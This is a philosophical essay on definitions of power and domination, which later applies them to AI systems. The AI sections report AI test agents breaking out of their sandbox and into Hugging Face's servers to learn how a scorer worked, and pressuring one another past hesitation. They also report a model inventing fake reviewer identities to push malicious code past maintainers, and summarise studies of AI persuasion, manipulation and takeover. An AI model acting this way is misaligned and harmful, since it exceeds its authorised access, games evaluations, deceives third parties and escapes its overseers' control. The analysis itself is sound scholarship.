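Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that B's freedom depends on how likely A is to interfere. On their view, as Moen puts it, nobody becomes unfree merely because someone else has the power to interfere. They can still explain most of what is wrong with having a master, for reasons Carter and Shnayderman (2018) set out in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. A slave who avoids punishment by flattering her master cannot both speak her mind and be left alone, so she has lost that combination of options. And if he leaves her alone because he is kind or in a good mood, his attitude may change or a harsher master may replace him.

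Small probabilities can add up to a large loss of freedom. Suppose that each day the master has a 1 per cent chance, independent of other days, of stopping her from doing what she wants. The chance that she can do as she likes every day for a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026. On Carter's measure, he therefore prevents that combination of actions with a probability of about 0.97.

If the chance is only 1 in 10,000 a day, the corresponding probability falls to about 0.04. Carter would say that this master hardly restricts her freedom, but Pettit would say that she is unfree because she still needs his permission. Carter and Kramer reply that such a master is highly unrealistic, and that if he existed, nobody could describe his slave as living in precariousness and constant fear. Goldwater notes that they concede that interference with a slave becomes contingent rather than conceptually necessary,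 which Pettit finds inadequate.

Carter and Shnayderman argue that the mere possibility of interference can't be enough to make B unfree. Any passer-by could stab her in the back with a kitchen knife, so by that standard she would never be free to do anything. Pettit can reply that the passer-by would go to prison and so doesn't have the power to interfere with impunity. Christian List and Laura Valentini, the article's main targets, can't give this reply because they count both checked and unchecked interference as sources of unfreedom.

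Carter and Shnayderman use a different example against Pettit, in which some group might always seize the state and gain unchecked power over everybody. Pettit could reply that people who might acquire such power later do not have it now. That reply works less well against Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), which starts from power that Pettit wants the people to have already. Simpson argues that if the people are strong enough to resist the government, they are strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit reject this charge in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

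Simpson's argument depends on treating the people as one agent. Millions of citizens could gang up on B, but until they have a way to decide to do so, it is doubtful that anyone has the power to interfere with her at will. Lukes denied for the same reason that the families who moved to the suburbs had power over those they left behind.

The dispute about probability matters less for defining power over others than for defining freedom. The master has power over the slave even if he would never interfere, because he could do so whenever he chose. Pettit better explains why the law should abolish the master's position, while Carter better explains why people would prefer a kind master to a cruel one.

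### Three tests

The master would have to act to use his power, but Abizadeh argues that some people get results through their power without acting. He defines an agent's power as the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. This power is "agential" if it works through the agent's intentional actions, and "elicitory" if it works without them. He sets three tests.

The *welcome test* applies to both kinds. After the event, the test is whether A favoured the outcome; before the event, it is whether the outcome would come about if A favoured it. Mill's unwanted power over his wife passes the second version, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

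Agential power must also pass the *intentional action test*, which requires that the outcome come about through something A does intentionally. Finally, the *linkage test* requires that A's favouring the outcome help to explain the intention he acts on. Abizadeh illustrates this with a spirit that reverses the effect of everything a master does to his slave, so that he treats her well when he means to treat her badly, and vice versa. While he doesn't know this, he never gets what he wants. Once he finds out, he can get it by aiming at the opposite. He then exercises power over her, although he never intends the result.

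The link is looser in the case of the film mogul, who liked the deference people showed him on set but hadn't coerced women in order to get it. His imprisonment fails the welcome test.

Abizadeh loosens the link further to cover regrettable side effects. If A favours a package of outcomes, and also favours bringing it about by his own power, he exercises power over every part of it, including the parts he dislikes. This condition is too broad. Suppose the mogul had foreseen that he would go to prison and decided that it was worth it. His imprisonment would then be part of a package he favoured, and by Abizadeh's condition he would have exercised power in getting himself imprisoned.

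None of the tests requires A's action to be decisive. Abizadeh imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them would be strong enough but one would not, so no assassin could kill the victim alone or save him by standing back. Under Dahl's formula, none of them has power over the outcome. Abizadeh counts each as a partial cause, because each belongs to two of the three pairs that would have been enough.

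White flight had a similar structure. Suppose a city school must close if 60 of its 100 families leave, and 80 leave. Each of the 80 belongs to many groups of 60 that would have been enough to close the school, so each is a partial cause of the closure. Abizadeh says members of the upper classes exercise power when their actions foreseeably help to keep others in misery, even if they regret it. But by his own test, they must also favour bringing about the package by their own power. That may be true of the mogul, who enjoyed having his way, but it is much less likely to be true of a family that moved only because it wanted a garden.

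### The godfather's men

Abizadeh's main example of power without action is a mafia godfather whose men know his aims so well that they carry out his wishes without a word from him. A police officer is building a case against the godfather, who doesn't know about it but would want the officer dead if he did. His men kill the officer without telling him.

He has done nothing, so the killing fails the intentional action test. Yet it happened because of his position and his wishes, and if he had wanted the officer to live, his men would have acted accordingly. Many people would say that he is more powerful than a gangster who has to plead with his men or bribe them. Abizadeh describes three versions, which differ in why the men obey:

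- The *vengeful* godfather might kill men who failed him, so they act on his anticipated reactions.
- The *figurehead* cannot punish anyone. His men follow his wishes because rival gangs would destroy them if they didn't act together, and his wishes give them something to coordinate around.
- The *old* godfather is bedridden and has no rivals left, but his men have served him for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else.

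Abizadeh argues that the killings that made the vengeful godfather's reputation were exercises of power, and that they created a position from which he now benefits passively. This is his reply to critics who might say that the godfather's power still comes from his actions. Some people can benefit passively without even having a reputation of their own. A government may keep company taxes low because it knows that owners of giant corporations generally move to wherever taxes are lowest. A particular owner then gets low taxes without ever having moved or threatened to.

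Another objection is that the godfather's power consists in what he would do if his men let him down. Abizadeh replies that the godfather would have the same power even if he couldn't punish them, as long as they believed he could. This is true of anyone who bluffs successfully. The objection also doesn't apply to the figurehead or the old man, whose men expect no punishment.

Abizadeh concedes that if the godfather has already decided to punish disloyalty and is holding back only because no one has been disloyal, then holding back is itself an intentional action, and his power is agential. The same distinction applies to B's deleted complaint. If her employer has decided to dismiss anyone who complains, he exercises agential power over her by waiting. If he is merely disposed to do so and has never thought about it, he elicits her silence. In both cases, Abizadeh can say that the employer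 got her silence through his power.

### Power or luck

Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would disagree with much of this. Barry distinguished people who do well by exercising power from "passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Dowding calls it "systematic luck" when people regularly get what they want because of their place in society, without having to do anything. On this view, an owner who enjoys low taxes because the government fears that *other* firms will leave is lucky rather than powerful.

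Abizadeh agrees that many benefits are only luck. A neighbour might happen to splash water on A's parched garden. A working water system might give A clean water all his life, but the taps would still run with water if he came to prefer kombucha. Neither outcome depends on what A wants. A has elicitory power only if outcomes would systematically vary with his preferences. He has power if the neighbour waters the garden to please him, because of A's standing in the community, and would have left it alone if A had wanted that.

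| What happened | Did A favour it? | Did it come about through A's intentional act? | Did his favouring it help explain the act? | Abizadeh's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief robs a man who takes out his wallet | No | Yes | No | No exercise of power |
| The mogul coerces women into sex | Yes | Yes | Yes: he intended it | Agential power |
| Others defer to the mogul on set | Yes | Yes | Yes, through his wish to subordinate women | Agential power |
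| The mogul goes to prison | No | Yes | No | No exercise of power |
| The godfather's men kill the officer | Yes | No | – | Elicitory power: his wishes could have changed the outcome |
| A neighbour happens to splash the garden | Yes | No | – | Luck: his wishes would have changed nothing |

Abizadeh also describes a society in which people take care to treat light-skinned people the way those people want to be treated. A darker-skinned man buys a cream that lightens his skin, and people start treating him as he wants. He has exercised power, since he acted in order to get that treatment. Abizadeh suggests it would be odd to say that someone born with light skin has no such power just because he gets the same treatment without spending anything.

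This is a good answer to Barry and Dowding about the godfather, but Abizadeh extends it to a case where it works less well. A small business owner cannot leave the area because of family duties. Hundreds of other owners could leave, so the government keeps taxes low to keep them there. If all these businesses came to need better-educated workers, the owners would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes. The immobile owner's preferences cause none of this, yet Abizadeh says he has power, because the tax rate varies with what owners like him want.

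Suppose, though, that he alone reads about child poverty and decides he would rather pay more tax. The other owners still want low taxes, so the rate stays the same. He gets what he wants only as long as he agrees with the others, like a senator who happens to share the majority's opinions. Abizadeh could say that the owner's position in the economy shapes his preferences, so they seldom change on their own. That explains why he so often gets what he wants, but not why we should call it his power. "Systematic luck" describes him better, and the owners who could leave are the ones with power over the government.

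### Failing to disown a benefit

Abizadeh thinks power still has much to do with responsibility, even if the godfather has power over the officer without doing anything. He doubts that people are responsible only for what they choose. We resent friends who forget important occasions, for example, or who show contempt without meaning to. He suggests that people are answerable for attitudes that respond to their own judgement. The godfather can therefore be to blame for wanting his enemies dead, even though he gave no order.

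Abizadeh adds that different kinds of power may justify different demands. Someone who was one of many partial causes of an outcome may have been unable to prevent it, which can excuse him. Someone who elicits harm through his preferences may owe an apology or compensation and deserve social disapproval, but perhaps the state should not punish him, because he made no choice. If someone's power consists only in wanting what others want, resentment is probably unwarranted, though people might still ask him to help prevent the harm.

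He does not defend a responsibility account, however. In his view, having power over others need not be wrong and may even benefit them. Where everyone follows a norm of giving up seats to people who find it hard to stand, a man on crutches has the power to get a seat without asking. It makes little sense to require him to answer for the obstacle he has put in another passenger's way. A responsibility account has to exclude him or say he has a perfectly good answer.

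It can include the godfather without relying on blame for attitudes. He didn't know about this officer, but he knew how his men behaved and could have told them to kill nobody without his order. His failure to disown what they do for him is an omission, which Connolly's and Kristjánsson's definitions both cover. We could say that A exercises power over B if A knows that others restrict B's options for his sake, or that B restricts herself for fear of him, and he could stop this but doesn't. The old godfather meets this condition as long as he can still speak.

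Some forms of disowning change nothing and require no sacrifice from A. B's employer might tell his staff that his door is always open, but they might not believe him. Pettit contrasts domination with the "subordination" to which the philosopher Niko Kolodny objects, which depends partly on how the people involved behave and feel. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a stronger party can presumably end subordination by refusing to use or endorse his power. He cannot end domination that way, because he could change his mind the next day. So the employer would have to give up some of his ability to retaliate, for example by signing a binding promise. Mill could not bind himself in that way, so his failure to do so was not an exercise of power over his wife.

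The condition doesn't apply to the immobile owner acting alone, because disowning his low taxes changes nothing. He may share political responsibility in Hayward's sense, and could join other owners in asking for a higher rate. No one can disown every advantage. A man whom shop assistants always serve first can let the next customer go ahead, but he won't notice most of the favours people do him. It is reasonable to expect him to refuse those he knows about when refusing is easy and would help someone else.

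Suppose B's employer does sign the promise, but B still deletes her drafts because she fears that no other firm would hire someone known to complain. Her silence still saves him money, but he no longer exercises power over her by accepting it. The people who could now change her situation are the other employers and the legislators who could forbid them to ask about past complaints.

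## 2022 to 2026: who holds the power that an AI system exerts

Suppose B's firm now has an automated assistant that answers questions about pay. The supplier trained it to settle enquiries quickly, and it has learned to say that a deadline has passed, because staff then stop asking. It falsely tells B that she can no longer claim her overtime, and she believes it and gives up. Nobody at the firm or the supplier told the assistant to lie or knows that it did. B has lost the same wages as when her employer lied to her himself, but it is much less clear who A, the party with power over her, is.

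### Automatic authorities

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) applies its title to computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what their options will be. A search engine affects what people know about vaccination by choosing which pages to show first. A program that helps officials allocate housing or visas affects what people have. An image generator limits its users' options when it refuses to draw a celebrity's face.

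Lazar begins with Dahl's definition, but he also counts direct effects on B's interests, so breaking B's arm is an exercise of power in itself. He reserves the word "power" for relations between agents, and he thinks other concepts describe well enough how social structures shape people's prospects.

He measures power by its degree (how much A can affect B), its scope (how much of B's life A can affect) and its concentration (how many people are subject to A). Automation can increase all three. For example, a lender might once have repossessed cars from three in ten borrowers who missed a payment. If software now disables every such car until the borrower pays, the chance of the penalty rises from 0.3 to nearly 1, although the penalty is no harsher. Concentration can matter even when the degree is tiny. If a recommendation system makes each of ten million voters 0.1 percentage points more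 likely to switch from one party to another, M is only 0.001 for each voter, but the second party can expect to gain 10,000 votes and the first to lose as many.

According to Lazar, who holds this power depends on whether people effectively control the system. If the people who design or deploy it do, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the system itself may exercise power. As a rough test, he proposes that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users, which does not require the chatbots to be conscious or to be moral agents.

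The control condition helps identify mere tools, but it is too strict for agents in general. A line manager whose decisions the owner can overrule still has power over B, because the owner usually doesn't intervene. Similarly, the pay assistant could have some power over B while the supplier has power over both. Control also comes in degrees. The supplier can withdraw the assistant tomorrow, but it can't predict each answer and doesn't know about the lie.

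Lazar treats whether someone has power and whether that power is justified as separate questions. To answer the second, he asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on their phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if they weighed privacy against public health correctly, public health authorities should have made that decision. He can say that the companies had power before he decides whether they had any right to it, which is harder on an account that defines power by responsibility.

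### What people could lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers what would happen to people if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. He uses "power" to mean things such as money and technology that help agents pursue many different goals. He distinguishes three ways this could leave people in a worse position.

*Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power over what one does. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses that power for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is the loss of power to build a good life, for instance by finding food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops.

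Only domination is a form of power over others. If automated firms outbid everyone for land and electricity, people might be unable to afford homes even though no system was trying to control them. People might also live comfortably while machines made every important collective decision.

Bales does not claim that any of this is likely. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power, guesses that they will not seek it insatiably, and concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful systems. But the possibility of domination is a useful test for definitions. Machines might, for example, be able to imprison anyone who disobeyed them, so that everyone obeyed. If machines cannot be morally responsible, a responsibility account implies that they would have no power over these people.

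A defender of that account could say that the machines' builders hold the power instead. This is plausible while the builders can still intervene, but not after they have died or begun to obey the machines themselves. The defender would then have to compare the machines to a flood, which also leaves people with few options. The comparison is poor because people cannot obey a flood, or learn what it would punish and act accordingly.

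### The responsibility gap

It may seem that no one is fully answerable for what an AI system does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, and that when a machine keeps learning in use, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does.

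Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a commander sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to blame him for a choice he could not predict, or to blame programmers who had warned him about the risk. Blaming the weapon makes no sense either, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

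The most direct reply is that people who release a system they cannot predict are responsible for taking that risk. If the supplier of the pay assistant rewarded it for closing enquiries and never checked whether its answers were true, the supplier can hardly claim that the lie was a surprise. This reply is weaker if the supplier tested the assistant thoroughly and the employer checked a sample of its answers every week. A few false answers may still get through, and both could show that they had done all that anyone could reasonably expect.

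Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no such gap, because holding people responsible includes several practices, and we can ask for an explanation even where blame would be unfair. Maximilian Kiener suggested in 2022 that people can also voluntarily take responsibility for what a system has done. John Danaher, also in 2022, accepted that there are gaps but welcomed some of them because they can relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. B's overtime is not a tragic choice, so Danaher's argument gives her little reason to accept the gap. Kiener's proposal helps her only if somebody volunteers. Tigard's argument is the most useful to her, and it fits well with Kristjánsson's low standard, which requires only that it be appropriate to demand a reason.

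On a responsibility account, whether anyone exercised power over B depends on how this dispute is resolved. The supplier exercised power over B if it is responsible for the false deadline. If nobody is responsible, then nobody exercised power over B, even though B lost the same wages. The assistant didn't exercise power in either case, as long as it cannot be morally responsible for anything.

Dahl's formula doesn't have this consequence. The employer's false email about the deadline had an M of 0.24, and the figure would be the same if the assistant had written the email unprompted. Dahl said he was considering only relations among people, but the formula doesn't depend on this restriction. If we drop it entirely, though, a thunderstorm has power over everyone it keeps indoors. Lazar's requirement that A be able to do otherwise excludes the storm, but he would need to say more about what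 that ability is, since even a thermostat does something different when the temperature changes.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

Two incidents in July 2026 show how much these choices matter. The definitions all predate the incidents, so the verdicts below are inferences from them, not judgements by Dahl, Kristjánsson or Abizadeh.

In the first incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, but meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

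*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised in a software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so the agents' motives are less certain than the attack itself.

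The agents did close one of Hugging Face's options. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, so Hugging Face could no longer keep those repositories private. Carter would call this preclusion, not power, because the intrusion did not depend on any choice by Hugging Face's staff.

The attack also changed Hugging Face's behaviour. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It would not have made that report without the attack, so M is close to 1 for that action. But a burglary also leads the victim to call the police, and few people would say that this shows the burglar's power over the victim. Dahl's formula includes such effects because it does not take into account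 what A wants.

The agents' effects on one another are closer to Dahl's idea of power. One agent coordinated much of the work, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled the records of 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to that agent. In another exchange, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because it had no authorisation. A second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. This resembles the policeman who directs drivers at a junction, though neither agent had the authority to approve the action.

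Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* discusses moral competence, roughly the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, as one condition of being morally responsible. An agent that stays out of an attack because it recognises that the attack is wrong appears to have some of that ability. But the agent that hesitated gave way to a message from a stranger, and it is unclear what any of the agents could do to make amends to Hugging Face. The refusals make it harder to assume that no AI system could ever be morally responsible, but they don't show that these agents were.

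OpenAI was much more clearly answerable. It had several chances to prevent the attack, although it stresses that no human directed it. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

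OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. So there is little or no responsibility gap. The leaders who dealt with the problem in early July apparently didn't know about the message board. That may excuse them personally, but not the company, which had the information and failed to pass it on.

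OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on this point. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". OpenAI therefore admits only in the shorter account that it owed Hugging Face an earlier response.

OpenAI showed no sign of welcoming the result. It said the incident should never have happened, quarantined the model mainly responsible, and delayed other training. A company might say and do this to protect its reputation, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how they had obtained the flags.

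### Whether OpenAI exercised power

OpenAI therefore exercised power over Hugging Face under Kristjánsson's definition but not under Abizadeh's. Kristjánsson's definition applies because the agents restricted Hugging Face's options and it is appropriate to ask OpenAI why it didn't stop them. The break-in fails Abizadeh's welcome test.

OpenAI also differs from Abizadeh's godfather, whose men do what he wants without orders. OpenAI wanted its agents to leave other companies alone, but they attacked one.

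Abizadeh can still say that OpenAI had power over Hugging Face in July and did not exercise it, much as Mill had power over his wife. OpenAI could presumably have used the same models to break in on purpose.

Abizadeh's verdict is more convincing as a description of power. Hugging Face suffered because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and calling this an exercise of OpenAI's power is as strange as saying that the forgetful caretaker exercised power. Kristjánsson's definition would give the same result if it were amended to require A to know that B's options depend on him, at least for the period before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. But Hugging Face would want an answer to Kristjánsson's question. It can demand that OpenAI explain its failure to control the agents without claiming that OpenAI exercised power over it.

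By Lazar's test, the agents themselves held the power if they were outside OpenAI's effective control. It is fair to say they were in the days before 19 July. OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any moment, but it did not know that it needed to, so it had control only in a limited sense.

### A maintainer who refused

The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran two simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

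In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure them. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised the institute's technical paper on his blog, describes how it used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong with the code. It timed the false review to appear a few minutes after its own reply to a critic. A maintainer still refused to approve the code.

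The agent did not close any option for the maintainer, who could refuse the code and did. On Dahl's formula, it may still have had some power over maintainers in general, even though it failed with this one, since one refusal is not enough to determine M. Suppose a false review raises the chance that a maintainer approves malicious code from 0.05 to 0.25. M is then 0.20, although three out of four maintainers still refuse. AISI observed that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

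It did change someone else's behavior. A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and ran it in an isolated environment to check, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. He probably would not have opened the code otherwise, but he did so to expose the agent, not to help it.

Responsibility is more widely spread here than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic developed the model and AISI set up the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened, that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that nobody was monitoring the runs adequately. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so agents believed they could not solve the task within its intended limits. But nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and it sometimes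 misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed.

AISI had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, whereas Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. He had the benefit of hindsight, but OpenAI had publicly disclosed on 21 July, four days before the behaviour at AISI began, that its agents had played a part in the Hugging Face attack. By then it was reasonable to ask any tester why its agents could reach real people. Anthropic may have to answer for the model's tendency to deceive, but it had much less control over the test conditions.

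AISI did not welcome the agent's attempt or the approval the agent was seeking. AISI exists to discover such behaviour, and its report presents the discovery as valuable, but that does not mean it wanted the agent to deceive this maintainer.

The table compares the verdicts on who exercised power in the two incidents.

| A and B | Dahl's formula | Kristjánsson | Abizadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents and Hugging Face | Yes: it responded to their attack | No, unless the agents can be morally responsible | Yes, if software can favour outcomes and act intentionally |
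| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes: it responded to the effects of OpenAI's test | Yes: OpenAI owes it a reason for not stopping the agents | No: OpenAI did not favour the break-in |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | Unclear: one refusal does not reveal the probabilities | No, unless Mythos 5 can be morally responsible | No: it did not get the approval it sought |
| AISI and the maintainer | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably not: he could refuse the code at little cost | No: AISI did not favour the attempt |

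Connolly's definition would change the verdict in the last row. False reviews make it harder for a maintainer to recognise which changes are safe, and AISI was partly responsible for them. By this definition, AISI therefore exercised power over the maintainer even though he made the right decision. Anyone who finds this odd has a reason to count A's influence as power only if it succeeds, at least in cases of attempted deception.

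### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Legislators also have to decide whom to hold answerable when an AI system deceives people. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024, in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. The article combines several of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for power, though it never uses the word.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that employs subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban can therefore cover influence that isn't hidden, which fits Klenk's view of manipulation better than that of Susser and colleagues. It applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause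 them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, a condition close to Dahl's definition of power. That decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

Because an effect is enough, a supplier cannot avoid the ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" complicates this, because the article doesn't specify whose purpose counts. If a technique is purposefully deceptive only when a person chose it, the pay assistant that learned to lie by itself might fall outside the ban. If it is enough that the system produces false answers because they end enquiries, the assistant is covered. The second reading fits the reference to effects better.

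The recitals, which explain the Act's aims, partly support a broad reading. Recital 29 says that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm, but it cautions against presuming an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion results from factors outside the system that they could not control or reasonably foresee. This limit resembles Lukes's condition that the powerful could have known what they were doing.

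The Act holds people and organisations responsible, not the AI system. Those who develop a system and market it under their own name are its providers, and those who use it in their work are its deployers. In B's case the supplier is the provider and her employer is the deployer, so the ban can apply to both. Authorities can impose fines of up to 35 million euros or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

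Even if European law covered the maintainer's case, Article 5(1)(a) would be hard to apply. He refused the code, so the agent did not cause him to take a decision he would not otherwise have taken. The break-in at Hugging Face is further from the article's scope, because the agents exploited software flaws and did not need to distort anyone's decision.

B's claim could also fail for lack of significant harm if the assistant has cost her only a few hours' overtime. But the article covers harm to groups as well as individuals. If the assistant gave the same false deadline to 5,000 employees and each lost 200 euros, they would have lost a million euros between them, and the supplier would find it much harder to call the harm insignificant.

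## 2025 to 2026: experiments on persuasion and threats by AI systems

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system causes people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, and showing this requires a comparison group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments randomly assigned people to talk to an AI system or to a human persuader.

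### AI systems against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Some discussed the proposal with one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and others discussed it with a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

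The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still did better than the debaters and every other group.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
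|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it made no statistically significant difference to their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation would be.

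Dahl's formula measures a difference between two probabilities, so it can be applied to the share of participants who changed sides, but not to a 13-point rise on a scale of agreement. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. If w is assigning an opponent to an AI instead of a human, and x is changing sides, the estimated difference gives M = 0.165. A campaign manager deciding whether to replace her canvassers would want that figure, but it understates the AI's whole effect on opponents because the human persuaders were changing minds too.

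The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so for the act of donating something, the M of using the AI instead of a canvasser is 0.06. Much of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more. The formula measures only whether B does x, so it misses this difference unless x specifies an amount.

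The effects had also faded when the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Among people from the fourth experiment who received a new bonus, the researchers detected no difference in the amounts given. A single conversation seems to give A power over what B does the same day but very little over what she thinks months later.

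The participants could keep their opinions and their money, so they lost no options. On Carter's analysis, the AI could have exercised power over them but not made them less free. It is less clear whether the influence was hidden. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but someone can follow and check an argument without knowing who wrote it. The false claims are more troubling, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Connolly's definition would separate persuasion by accurate claims from persuasion by inaccurate ones, but the overall results combine them.

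In the experiments, the researchers chose which side each AI argued for. Elsewhere, the company that built the system makes that choice first, and then the user does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everybody had equal access to them. This would be the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described. If no leading model would argue for paid overtime, researchers who studied only the conversations that took place would miss the developers' influence.

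### Telling a model to manipulate

A high M can come from either a good argument or a trick. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind came closer to separating the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

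Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About two-thirds of them discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into the riskier fund. For half of these people, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The remaining participants read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

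The table gives the share of people who started on the opposite side and switched to the side the model or the cards promoted. The values of M are calculated from these shares, with the cards as the comparison.

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model told not to deceive | Cards | M when told to manipulate | M when told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
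| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% | 0.09 | −0.06 |

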